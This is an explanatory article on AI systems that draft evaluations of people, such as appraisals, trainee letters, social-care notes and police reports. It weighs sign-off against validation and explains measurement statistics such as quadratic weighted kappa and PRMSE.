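# AI-Drafted Evaluations of People in Permanent Records

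## How AI drafts come to sit in people's files

An AI-drafted evaluation is a judgment of a person's work, conduct, ability or needs, first drafted by an AI system. The person being judged is the subject. Someone with authority in the matter, the signer, reads the draft, may edit it, and signs it. The signed text usually goes into a permanent record, a file that an institution keeps for years and that people who know neither the signer nor the subject will read.

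Institutions have long written evaluations of people, and AI systems now draft many kinds of them. Managers use AI to draft annual appraisals. Teachers use it to propose grades and write comments on school reports, and senior doctors use it for letters that vouch for a trainee's competence. Social workers use it for assessments of the care a person needs, and some police forces use software to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text in response to text.

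A review counts as AI-drafted only if AI composed it, though surveys tend to group these reviews with ones that AI only polished. Many managers use AI only for polishing, according to *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026), and a manager who wrote the first version has already decided what to say. In HR Dive, Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended that managers paste in a finished review, with the names removed, and ask the model to assess its fairness and tone. She thought it was more common for managers to use AI "as an ignorant ghost-writer assistant" that composes the review from a basic prompt.

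### One evaluation, from notes to file

In this invented example, Tomasz Wilk is a second-year trainee in internal medicine. Dr Farrow runs the training programme and must give the hospital a written evaluation of every trainee each June.

Her source material is eleven short forms that supervisors filled in over the year, mostly ticks with a line of comment. One, from a night in November, reads, "Called me 40 min after nurse flagged falling BP. Patient fine. Talked it through, good reflection." Another reads "quiet on rounds", and in a third the supervisor praises the way Wilk handled a frightened family. The teaching office adds an attendance log, which shows that he came to 31 of 40 sessions and that seven of the nine he missed followed a night shift. Two supervisors who thought well of Wilk never sent in a form, which shows how an error can enter before any software runs.

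The hospital's system then combines this material with a template that has a heading for areas of development. Nobody can submit the form with that heading blank, so the software produces a weakness for every trainee, including those who have none worth recording.

The draft is 300 words long and mostly favourable. Its section on areas of development reads: "Dr Wilk shows a pattern of delayed escalation and would benefit from greater confidence in team communication. Engagement with formal teaching has been inconsistent." (Escalation means calling a senior colleague when a patient gets worse.) The software described one night as a pattern and left out the supervisor's remark about good reflection. It didn't invent any events, although language models sometimes do, and social workers have caught a tool reporting suicidal thoughts that nobody had voiced.

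Farrow reviews fourteen such drafts in an afternoon. She worked beside Wilk for two weeks in September and remembers him as quiet, so the paragraph sounds right to her. She changes "inconsistent" to "variable" and adds a sentence about his kindness to patients. She does not open the eleven forms, and without them she cannot see the one mistake that matters.

Farrow then signs the evaluation. When she wrote these evaluations herself, a reader knew from her signature that she had formed the judgment. Now it could mean that she checked each sentence against the forms, or that she read the text once and found nothing odd, and a reader can't tell which. The programme office files the signed version without the draft or the prompt, and destroys the supervisors' forms a year after Wilk finishes training.

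Five years later, Wilk applies for a post at another hospital. Its credentials committee, which decides which doctors may practise there, requests his training file. A committee member who has never met Wilk or Farrow reads the phrase "pattern of delayed escalation" and copies it into the committee's notes.

Newcastle City Council has published an account of a real process with much the same steps. Its adult social care staff record conversations with residents on a council device, using Magic Notes, a product from the company Beam. One set of models turns the speech into text, and a language model from OpenAI summarises it. The practitioner corrects the transcript and draft summary, then pastes the result into the council's case management system as the official case note. Under the council's rules, the output is not a finished product until the practitioner has reviewed it thoroughly. If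 a resident objects to being recorded, staff take notes with pen and paper instead, and the resident's care is not affected.

Newcastle's process is sounder than Farrow's because it draws on a recording of the whole conversation rather than fragments, and because the signer was present. But it is just as hard to tell how carefully the draft was reviewed. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reports in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) on a study of 17 local authorities, where some social workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. Nobody yet knows how much checking is enough.

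### How a summary turns facts into judgments

A factual statement is one that a log, a recording or a witness could confirm or refute. An evaluative statement applies a standard to the facts. The statement that Wilk rang his supervisor 40 minutes after the nurse's warning is factual. Saying he was late is evaluative, because it assumes some view of how soon he should have rung, and the November form doesn't include one. The word "pattern" implies repeated behavior but is based on one occasion. The phrase "greater confidence" implies that a trait in Wilk was the cause, which no supervisor had proposed. Nine absences in the attendance log, most of them after night shifts, likewise became a remark about his engagement.

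This can happen without a false sentence in the source, because summarising involves choosing what to keep, grouping it and naming the group. Organisational psychologist Andrew Whyatt-Sames described an example in People Managing People's *Continuous Performance Feedback Sounds Transformative*. At a business of 2,000 people, an AI summary called an employee a "strong communicator", and the line manager agreed on the grounds that the data were all there. The model had been counting attendance at meetings as a sign of communication, and nobody had told the managers. This is one anecdote from a consultant who advises firms on such systems, so it does not show how often this happens, but it does show how a manager can endorse a judgment without knowing what fact it is based on.

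The same facts can also lead to opposite judgments. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researcher Sam Rickman had language models summarise real care notes twice, changing only the person's gender. In one case, Google's Gemma model described Mr Jones as "unable to access the community", while Mrs Jones, despite problems with mobility and memory, "is able to manage her daily activities". A social worker who had the notes might accept either sentence, but a stranger deciding who needs help at home would probably put Mr Jones first. Parker argues that "transcription tool" is becoming a misnomer because many of the products also summarise, write reports and support decisions, and errors in that work are harder to spot than a misheard word.

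Managers who write evaluations themselves also leap from fact to judgment, often carelessly, as any manager who has written "reliable" has done. But a manager who writes "slow to ask for help" normally has some occasion in mind and can name it when the employee objects, whereas Farrow would have none to name if asked about the pattern. CARE quoted a similar point from Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, who said of the Ada Lovelace Institute's study that time spent writing "helps you make sense of what you have heard".

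### What time does to the record

In June, Farrow could still correct the mistake by checking the forms or calling the November supervisor. Within a few years, the sentence will be unchanged, but the supervisor will have forgotten the night, the forms will be gone, and Farrow may have moved on.

Retention rules can leave a case note on file after its source has been deleted. Beam deletes Newcastle's recordings, transcripts and summaries within 120 days, while the council keeps the case note for as long as its statutory schedules require. There is good reason to delete the recordings, which hold health details, criminal history and other information that should not stay on a supplier's servers. But after four months, nobody can compare the note with the conversation unless the practitioner copied the full transcript into the council's records.

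People also use records for purposes the writers did not have in mind. Farrow wrote to help plan Wilk's third year, and the committee read her text to decide whether to let him practise. In social care, records affect decisions even more directly. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tested an AI note-taking tool with four social workers in South Korea. They point out that social work documentation determines who is eligible for help and whose needs the welfare system recognises. Newcastle correctly stresses that Magic Notes makes no decisions, but it also lists care planning and assessments among the decisions that the notes inform.

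Copying does further damage because each copy looks like a separate source. Once the committee has its own note about delayed escalation, a later reader finds two documents that agree and no sign that one came from the other. Software may speed up this copying. Citi has a tool that collects material about an employee from the bank's internal systems before it drafts a review, and Summers described AI agents that use a person's past performance to check a manager's feedback for bias. If last year's AI-drafted review is among the inputs, its errors will carry over into this year's draft.

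### How common the practice is

The newest figure for managers comes from a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33% of whom had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026) reported the figure and described it as slightly down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier.

That comparison is weak. The 41% comes from *When AI Sends the Layoff Email*, a survey by ZeroBounce, which sells email tools. ZeroBounce asked only 250 managers whether they had used AI to "draft or revise" a review, so the margin of error would be about six points either way even for a perfectly random sample. Headway's wording was if anything broader but produced the lower number, which suggests that the two firms reached different sorts of managers. A fair reading of the two surveys together is that a third of managers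 or somewhat more have used AI for reviews. Neither survey separates managers who had AI write the review from those who had it tidy their prose.

Much of this use happens outside the employer's own systems. The Predictive Index, which sells workplace assessments, surveyed 399 managers in July 2026, and 44% admitted entering employees' names or performance details into public AI tools, according to HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* (2026). CIO Dive reported that only 45% of the organisations in the survey had a written policy on AI in performance management.

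Some large employers have made AI drafting part of their performance reviews. Citi began letting staff draft their self-evaluations with AI in June 2025, and in October it gave managers Citi Performance Assist, a tool that writes the first draft of each evaluation. The bank told HR Dive that managers remain fully responsible for the final text. Employees may opt out, and fewer than 1% have, which Citi's head of total rewards took as a sign that they are comfortable with the tool. That may be true, but few people change a default, and they are even less likely to when it means refusing a tool their own manager uses.

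Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, uses a tool called PRIME to turn project leaders' notes into structured feedback drafts. According to BCG's *A Promise That Brings AI to Life Responsibly*, PRIME is used for around 65,000 forms a year and saves about 27,000 hours, or some 25 minutes a form. Managers who use a second tool, for year-end reviews in departments such as marketing, report saving an average of 80 minutes per review, and two-thirds of them say that it improves the result. BCG gives no figure for what the people being reviewed think of it.

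In British councils the spread has been fast:

| Who counted | When | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | early 2025 | 85 local authorities using one AI transcription tool |
| LSE | August 2025 | over half of England's local authorities using language models to support social workers |
| Beam, the supplier | December 2025 | more than 100 local authorities and 50,000 practitioners using Magic Notes |

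The figure in the last row is the company's own, from Astall (2025), *How local government is using AI to transform social care*. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care* gives a larger count of 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations, but this includes health services and central government, so it does not mean that the number of councils has doubled. The tools draft statutory assessments and care plans as well as case notes, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. AI drafting has since spread to children's services. Agilisys (2026), a vendor, reports that more than 40 councils have signed up to AI that drafts Education, Health and Care Plans, the legal documents that set out what support a child with special needs must receive. England had 718,800 such plans in force in January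 2026.

Nearly all these numbers measure uptake or hours saved. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most councils focus on the same things in their own evaluations and give less attention to the effect on professional judgment or on the people receiving care.

### Measurement terms and three positions

Judging Farrow's paragraph requires some terms, most of them from educational testing. The construct is the quality an evaluation is supposed to measure, which in Wilk's case is clinical judgment. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the evaluation. Farrow's text might be valid enough for planning a trainee's next year but not for making a hiring decision.

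Reliability is how closely repeated or independent evaluations of the same work agree. If the software processed Wilk's eleven forms twice and found a "pattern" only once, its reliability would be low. Subgroup bias is a systematic difference in evaluations between groups that the construct does not explain, and the two Joneses illustrate what one might look like. Drift is a change over time in how an evaluator judges the same work. It could occur when a supplier replaces a model, and Newcastle, like most buyers, relies on models that outside companies manage. Testing specialists developed these ideas mainly for scores, and they are harder to apply to a paragraph of prose.

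People who accept that Wilk's evaluation went wrong can still disagree about the remedy. The sign-off position is that review and signature by a responsible person are enough of a safeguard, which is roughly how Citi and Newcastle both describe their own arrangements. On this view, Farrow was at fault for not opening the forms. The validation position is that the hospital should not have used the system until it had evidence that the drafts support the decisions people base on them, the same evidence it would expect for a test score. The restriction position is that AI should not draft certain judgments of people at all, even with a careful human reviewer, probably including a verdict on a doctor's fitness to practise. Employers can combine these positions. JPMorgan, for example, lets managers write reviews with a chatbot but bars it from assigning the scores, according to Bloomberg Government's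 *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025).

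## The case that a signature is enough

On the sign-off position, who signs an evaluation matters much more than how it was drafted. In March 2024, Bryan Ackermann, who leads AI strategy at the consultancy Korn Ferry, told SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, that the author and the organisation are "ultimately responsible" for a performance review, whatever method produced the text. Similarly, England's Department for Education allows teachers to use AI to mark work and give feedback, but final responsibility stays with them and their school, according to Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025).

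People who hold this view expect some bad drafts and rely on the reviewer to catch them, so a bad draft does not refute their position. Ackermann tells organisations to treat every output as a working draft and to check it for inaccuracies, balance and biased language. Axon, an American company that sells body cameras and report-writing software to police forces, warns in its *Draft One User Guide* that outputs may be inaccurate and that users must verify them.

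### The arguments for it

The oldest argument is precedent, since professionals have long signed prose written by their staff. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot who dislikes AI-written evaluations, concedes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that specially trained clerks once produced much of the Army's correspondence. Several doctors describe their own shortcuts in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*. Ronald Rodriguez, a professor of urology in San Antonio, used to open an old letter, change the student's name and details, and add a few observations. Lisa Daniels Torrisi of Emory University gave her letters to her husband to polish. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* explicitly extends the precedent to AI, comparing the software to an assistant whose drafts the responsible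 supervisor must check.

Another argument is that somebody has to answer for an evaluation, and software cannot. Publication ethics bodies reason the same way about research papers. *Navigating the new frontier* explains that they refuse to list AI tools as authors because an author must take responsibility for the work, and that they leave this responsibility entirely with the humans. The person who signs an evaluation has often also watched the subject work. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the card company Ramp, uses AI at every step to summarise peer feedback and employees' work. He said in a Bloomberg story carried by Carrier Management (2025) that he still regards the review as "fundamentally from me".

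Another argument is that AI drafting saves time. The Department for Education wants teachers to spend less time on marking and more on face-to-face teaching. Military educators made a similar case in Small Wars Journal, adding that AI-drafted feedback would reduce "angry grading" by burnt-out instructors. Axon says police officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, and advertises Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera audio, as a way to halve that.

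The best evidence on whether AI drafting saves time comes from police forces, and it is mostly discouraging. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. That comparison could overstate the saving if officers used the software only for simpler incidents. A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, avoided this problem and found no saving. Officers there spent the time removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding missing facts, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. Police in Anchorage dropped Draft One after three months for much the same reason, EFF reports.

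These results weaken the argument from time, but they support the sign-off position in another way, because the Manchester officers were clearly reading and correcting the drafts. When a signer does save time, some of it may come from checking less. How long checking takes depends on where the content came from. Rodriguez now gives the software his own impressions of a student in no particular order, gets back an organised draft in about 30 seconds, and can compare it with what he remembers. A manager whose software drew on a year of project files would have to open them to check the draft.

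Perhaps the best argument is that without an AI draft, the evaluation is often late, thin or missing. Burke received his first award for moving to a new post two years late, and it was clearly another officer's award with his name substituted. He also cites a 2015 study in which many Army leaders skipped the quarterly counselling they owed their subordinates and made up dates for it. In medicine, residents often report insufficient or poor feedback, according to *More Than a Checkbox*, and supervising doctors often can't write it in enough detail, according to *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs*. Human ratings are also unreliable for reasons unrelated to software. Levick said he would feel bad about a review based on "the 2% of things" his manager had managed to read.

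Levick's point is a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that review is the safeguard. If software is useful because it reads the 98% that the manager can't get to, the manager has no independent knowledge of most of what the draft is based on. A manager could still check the two or three most important claims, which is much less work than reading everything, though much more than Farrow did.

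Some evidence suggests that AI improves on what busy people write. Robert Snedegar, a family doctor at West Virginia University, hoped to show that it did not. He and his colleagues had AI rewrite the recommendation letters for seven applicants. Ten faculty members preferred the AI versions overall, without knowing which they were. In a Canadian study of 13 letters, three programme directors preferred the human ones. Both studies are tiny and measured how the letters read. Snedegar's software also started from finished letters, so people had already judged the applicants.

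The claim that AI fixes missing evaluations is harder to defend. A reader can see that a form is blank or that a comment is only four words long, and can discount it. Two of Wilk's supervisors never sent in a form, but the draft read just as smoothly without their input. Dellarocas makes this objection about managers, who still work from incomplete observations while AI makes all their narratives sound equally convincing. The case is stronger when the evaluator has made the observations and only needs help writing them up. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* describes a trial in which software turned instructors' conversations with students into draft feedback, which the same instructors then edited.

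### How employers, doctors and police apply it

JPMorgan bans the use of AI to score employees or to decide their pay and promotions, and it warns managers who use its chatbot for wording that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment". According to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, the bank also calls AI output a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for what they submit.

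The ban on scores is clear and fairly easy to explain to staff, but it assumes that wording can be separated from judgment, and in a review it often can't. The phrase "pattern of delayed escalation" is the most damaging judgment in Wilk's file. A manager who reads such a phrase before choosing a score may well choose one to match. Employers also consult reviews when they decide on promotions, bonuses and layoffs. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that if the input to a review is flawed, every later decision "inherits that bias". JPMorgan's rule bars the chatbot from making the promotion decision, but the people who make it can still read sentences the chatbot wrote.

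David Walton, another employment lawyer, proposed a stricter rule to the same outlet. He said employers should always start with something a human wrote and use AI to build on it, rather than give the AI notes and ask for a full review. That would protect the manager's judgment better than a "starting point" does, because the manager would have to form a view before seeing the software's draft.

Medical educators have published a more detailed arrangement. A clinical competency committee is a group of senior doctors who review each trainee's progress, and its letters tell trainees where they stand. *From Data to Dialogue* (2026), presented at an emergency medicine conference in May, describes how one programme drafts these letters with a language model:

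1. The programme gathers supervisors' written evaluations, logs of procedures, attendance figures and notes of the committee's own discussion, removes identifying details, and sorts the material by area of competence.
2. Using set prompts, the model picks out recurring themes, strengths and areas for growth, matches them to national training milestones, and produces a letter with a standard structure.
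3. Faculty must review every letter. They have full editorial control and can change the language, add context and correct errors.
4. A standard statement tells the trainee that AI helped with the synthesis.

This is better than what happened to Wilk in at least two ways. The trainee knows about the software, and the inputs include the committee's discussion, so several people who know the trainee have already formed a view. But the risky step remains, because prompting the model for recurring themes can lead it to turn one November night into a pattern. The presenters report a "substantial reduction" in faculty time and say that trainees found the letters more specific and personal. They don't report how much time was saved or how often faculty corrected a draft, and the trainees' reactions don't show that the letters were accurate.

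Draft One requires officers to review the narrative, fill in blanks and sign off on its accuracy before submitting it. Agencies can restrict the software by type of incident or charge. Axon told Ars Technica that "officers remain fully responsible for the content", just as they are for reports they write themselves. But Belanger, in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (2025), also reports that Axon told at least one police department about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers get round the safeguards against submitting a draft unread. Even when the safeguards work, they can't ensure that an officer who fills in a blank has thought about the sentence next to it.

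### Is an AI draft like a junior's draft?

If Farrow's chief resident, a senior trainee, had drafted Wilk's evaluation, Farrow could have asked which nights "pattern of delayed escalation" referred to. The resident had read the forms and would have had to admit that there was only one night. The resident might also have mentioned the supervisor's remark about good reflection, or said that the paragraph seemed a bit harsh.

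Farrow could put the same question to a chatbot, and the answer might be correct. But the chatbot would generate new text from whatever forms it still had available, so its answer would not show why the earlier sentence came out as it did. It also would not normally mention a doubt that she had not asked about. Five years later, the credentials committee could call the former resident, who might remember something, but the model would have retained nothing about the case, and the supplier would probably have replaced it.

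The software can do better than a junior at showing the evidence behind a draft. Axon lets an officer see the draft, the transcript and the original footage side by side, and Dellarocas wants every piece of evidence that AI finds to link to its source document. Few residents would footnote an evaluation so thoroughly. If Farrow's hospital had bought software with such links, clicking on "pattern" would have shown her a single form. This advantage depends on the product's design and on the signer clicking the links.

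A resident who invents a pattern also risks embarrassment and a reputation for carelessness, which is a reason to take care before Farrow sees the draft. Over time, Farrow learns whose work needs a close reading. Users learn the habits of AI software too, but only from the errors they notice, and a new version may have different habits.

A junior in the same field also knows how people in that field read letters. In *Digital Signature* (Morgan, 2025), an orthopaedic surgeon describes how readers of recommendation letters weigh the difference between "excellent" and "outstanding", and argues that AI-written letters seem to lack this insiders' vocabulary. A signer who keeps the AI's adjective may send an unintended signal.

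The other precedents are good support for letting AI tidy a judgment that the signer has already made, but weaker support for letting it make the first judgment. Axon compares Draft One to the phone lines that many officers already use to complete reports, which they then sign. Draft One composes the narrative before the officer has written a word, whereas an officer on the phone decides what happened and in what order to tell it. Likewise, the opinions in the letter that Daniels Torrisi's husband received were already hers. *Hospitalist Perceptions and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* reports that doctors in one small survey mostly used AI to tidy judgments they had already made. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* accepts the comparison with an assistant but still urges researchers to rewrite everything the software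 produces in their own words.

### What has to be true

The sign-off position depends on two factual claims, the first of which is that signers notice errors. To do so, they need time and something to compare the draft with, either the source material or a good memory of the subject. The Manchester officers had been at the incidents they were writing about. Farrow had two weeks in September and an afternoon for fourteen drafts. In some experiments, people given AI tools relied less on their own judgment, which is a reason to doubt that good intentions can compensate for too little time or information.

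The other claim is that signers can be held to what they sign. That requires someone to discover the error, connect it to the signer and be willing to impose a consequence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that police officers accused of lying will blame the drafting software, Draft One, because it does not keep the original draft. A strict defender of sign-off would reply that the officer adopted the sentence by signing, whoever wrote it. But that holds officers accountable only to the extent that courts and employers are willing to enforce it.

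Holding the signer responsible also does not necessarily protect the person being evaluated. Jonathan Braman, who chairs a department at Henry Ford Health, told Morgan that "lazy writing is lazy writing", whether AI or a careless human produced it. He said he would hold an AI-written letter against the person who sent it, and probably against the student as well.

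## The case for validating AI evaluations like test scores

A signer reviews an evaluation after the software has written it. People who hold the validation position want evidence before the software writes anything. They would say that without that evidence, Farrow should never have had a draft to sign.

The position comes from educational measurement, the field that designs and evaluates tests. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, apply it to exam questions written by AI. Software can produce these questions in bulk, but many researchers who generated them never tried them out on students. Bulut and colleagues warn that untested questions could lead to wrong conclusions about students' abilities and unfairly affect their education. They want both expert oversight and trials, while buyers of drafting software have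 mostly accepted oversight alone.

Measurement specialists have been asking since the 1960s when a computer's judgment of someone's work is good enough to use.

### From word counts to language models

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, created the first essay-grading program, Project Essay Grade, to reduce the time teachers spent marking. In *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, Burstein and LaFlair (2024) write that the 1966 version relied on the fourth root of an essay's word count, so each additional word added less to the score. According to the exam board LanguageCert, Page also measured features such as sentence length and punctuation, and related them to marks given by people using regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others.

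Page's program could therefore predict a teacher's mark without assessing most of what the teacher had assessed. Good essays tend to be longer than bad ones, at least in exams, but length isn't what makes them good.

Later engines measured things closer to writing skill. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) reports that Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used an engine called e-rater since 1999. E-rater measures vocabulary complexity, the proportion of errors in grammar and usage, and signs of organisation and development, then combines them into a score. ETS researchers invited people to try to fool an early version and found that long, repetitive essays could distort its scores. According to ETS's *Score Essays with e-rater Engine*, the GRE and TOEFL both use e-rater alongside human raters.

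ETS recommends e-rater for essays scored on the quality of the writing rather than on whether their claims are correct. That limit is sensible, and it shows how different the trainee evaluation is from what these engines were built to score. The credentials committee cares whether what Wilk's evaluation says about him is true, not how well it is written.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for American state education agencies, Lorié and Dadey (2026) report that large language models now supplement the older engines in scoring essays, short answers and speech. These models can also write the comments that go with a score, which e-rater, with its list of features, could not do. But e-rater's designers chose its features and could say which of them had lowered a score. Lorié and Dadey call language models "black boxes" whose outputs generally cannot feasibly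 be explained.

### The chain from performance to decision

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two leading theorists of testing, treated validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, and the field now broadly agrees with them. A supplier can therefore validate its software's drafts only for a particular purpose, and a hospital with a different purpose needs different evidence.

Kane's method is to write out the assumptions that a person makes in getting from a performance to a decision, and then to look for evidence for each one. He thought that users of a test score make at least three:

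- the scoring is appropriate and unbiased
- the score would stay much the same if the person took the test again
- the score indicates how the person would perform outside the test

Carol Chapelle and colleagues expanded the list to six for the TOEFL exam. Burstein and LaFlair explain that the assumptions build on each other, so if an early one fails, the argument fails even when there is good evidence for the later ones.

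Chapelle's version begins with domain definition, the assumption that the performances reveal the ability in question. For Wilk, the performances are what he did on the shifts that eleven supervisors wrote about. Nobody chose those shifts to show how he responds when a patient gets worse, and only one form describes him doing so.

The next step is scoring, which goes from the forms to the statement about Wilk. The argument for his evaluation fails here because the software presented one night as a "pattern". Everything the committee later infers from the phrase depends on this step.

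Even if the software had correctly written "on one occasion", the committee would still have to assume that the result generalises, meaning that a different eleven supervisors, or a second draft from the same forms, would have produced much the same evaluation. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, since the two supervisors who never sent in a form both thought well of him.

The next assumption, called explanation, is that the performance reflects the construct. A 40-minute delay might reflect poor clinical judgment, but Wilk might also have been busy with another emergency, or the supervisor might have had a reputation for disliking calls. The absences in his attendance log may likewise reflect the night rota more than his commitment to learning.

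The committee extrapolates when it uses an evaluation of a second-year trainee to judge the doctor applying for a post five years later. Even a perfectly accurate evaluation would not justify that step on its own. A hospital could gather evidence for it by following its former trainees and checking whether those whose evaluations warned of delayed escalation had more trouble later. That would take years, and the software would probably have changed by then.

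The last link, utilisation, is whether people understand the evaluation and use it well. If Farrow planned Wilk's third year around a mistaken sentence, Wilk would get some coaching he didn't need. But he could lose a job if the committee relied on the same sentence, so the committee needs much better evidence than Farrow did.

A supporter of sign-off could reply that Farrow would have repaired the broken link by opening the forms. That is true for Wilk's evaluation, but she would not have learned whether the software routinely turns single events into patterns. Neither would the doctors who sign its drafts in other departments, because a signer reads one draft at a time, which makes a repeated error hard to notice. A hospital could check for such errors by comparing a sample of drafts with their source forms before anyone's evaluation went into a file.

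### What the testing Standards require

The main professional guidance on these questions is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement published jointly in 2014. Burstein and LaFlair list the five kinds of evidence it recommends. The last column below shows what each might mean for software that drafts trainee evaluations.

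| Kind of evidence | Example from testing | Possible counterpart for trainee evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks and topics fit the construct | Whether the forms and template cover clinical judgment |
| Response processes | Tracking test takers' eyes as they read | Tracing which forms each sentence draws on |
| Internal structure | Whether questions work alike for different groups | Whether the same events get the same wording for different groups |
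| Relations with other measures | Comparing test scores with later grades | Comparing drafts with supervisors' own independent judgments |
| Consequences | Studying how people use the scores | Studying what committees do with the phrases they read |

The *Standards* also cover automated scoring directly. Developers who use an algorithm to score complex responses should document what responses look like at each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. E-rater's developers could do this by explaining why each feature belongs in a measure of writing. A developer using a general-purpose language model can document the instructions and the results of trials, but can explain much less about why the model reached a given judgment.

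The 2014 edition appeared eight years before ChatGPT. It was still the current reference in July 2026, when Debelak and Ziegler (2026) took their definitions of validity, reliability and fairness from it in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*.

### How close the machine must come to a human

The *Standards* don't specify how good the evidence has to be. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. The guidelines cover whether the scoring suits the test's purpose, whether it agrees with human scores and with independent measures, whether it holds up across tasks, and how it affects different groups of people.

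Agreement with humans is only part of that framework, but it is the part with well-known pass marks. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports the three limits that testing programmes commonly take from the framework. Programmes can also apply a limit within each group of students, and WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives .10 as an example.

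| Measure | What it compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Machine scores with human scores | At least .70 |
| Degradation | Human–machine kappa with human–human kappa | A loss of less than .10 |
| Standardised mean difference | The machine's average with the human average | Less than .15 |
| The same, within each group | The two averages for that group | No more than .10 (WestEd's example) |

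Quadratic weighted kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Suppose a senior doctor and a software program at Farrow's hospital each graded the same 100 trainees as below, at or above the expected level.

| | Software: below | Software: at | Software: above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor: below** | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **Doctor: at** | 5 | 40 | 5 |
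| **Doctor: above** | 0 | 5 | 20 |

They gave the same grade to 20 + 40 + 20 = 80 trainees, so exact agreement is 80%. For kappa, the penalty for each trainee is the squared distance between the two grades. The grades differ by one for each of the other 20 trainees, so the total penalty is 20 × 1² = 20.

The next step is to work out the penalty that chance alone would produce. The doctor and the software each put 25 trainees in the bottom grade, 50 in the middle and 25 at the top. If they had assigned those grades independently, they would on average have differed by one grade on 50 trainees and by two grades on 12.5, for a penalty of 50 × 1² + 12.5 × 2² = 100. Kappa is 1 − 20/100 = .80, which passes.

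The match between 80% and .80 is a coincidence. If the 20 disagreements had all been between the bottom grade and the top, ten in each direction, exact agreement would still be 80%. But the penalty would be 80, and the new grade totals (30, 40 and 30) would give a chance penalty of 120. Kappa would then fall to 1 − 80/120 = .33.

The software might still fail on degradation. If two doctors who graded these trainees had a kappa of .85, replacing one of them with software would lower it by .05, which is acceptable. If their kappa were .92, the drop would be .12, and the software would fail even though its own kappa of .80 is respectable.

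Kappa also doesn't depend on which trainees the disagreements involve. In the table, the software graded ten trainees lower than the doctor did and ten higher. If the ten it marked down had all trained abroad, kappa would still be .80. That is a good reason to also compare the software's average grade with the doctor's within each group.

The standardised mean difference is simpler to calculate. Suppose that on a five-point scale the software's average grade is 3.62, the doctors' average is 3.50, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the grades spread, is 0.80. The difference is (3.62 − 3.50) / 0.80 = 0.15, which is exactly on the overall limit and well over WestEd's example for a single group. The averages would differ by 0.12 if the software gave 12 in every 100 trainees a grade one point higher than the doctors did, and the same grade to the rest.

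These limits also help answer the fair complaint that the validation position asks more of software than of people. Nobody tested Farrow's own evaluations before she was allowed to write them. But the degradation limit is based on how much humans disagree with each other, so the software only has to agree with a human nearly as well as another human would. There is also a reason to be stricter with software, because a habit in the software affects every trainee in every hospital that uses it, while Farrow's bad habits affect only the trainees she writes about.

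### Why passing is not enough

The limits are fairly lenient. Casabianca and colleagues explain that .70 was chosen because it corresponds to about half the variation in scores (.70 squared is .49), with the rest counted as error. That much error may be tolerable for one essay in an exam, where answers to many other questions dilute it, but an evaluation in a personnel file may be the only one the reader sees.

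Kappa also behaves oddly when nearly everyone gets the same result, as often happens in workplaces. Suppose a doctor has serious concerns about three trainees out of 100, and the software flags two others. They agree on 95 trainees, but kappa is slightly below zero because the software missed every trainee the doctor was worried about. Here the low kappa usefully reveals a problem that the 95% agreement hides. But because kappa depends on how common each grade is, it is also hard to compare between settings, and *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric for Automated Essay Scoring* lists this among several reasons not to rely on it alone.

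Human raters make mistakes too, so agreement with one of them is an imperfect target. Casabianca and colleagues examine a measure that tries to get round this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It compares the machine with the "true" human score, the average that a response would get if a great many people rated it:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine's scores) / (variance of the true scores)

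A perfect machine gets a PRMSE of 1, and one that gave everybody the average score would get 0. Casabianca and colleagues found a test item on which a machine easily passed the usual checks, with a kappa of .86 and a mean difference of .01, but predicted true scores badly, with a PRMSE of only .25.

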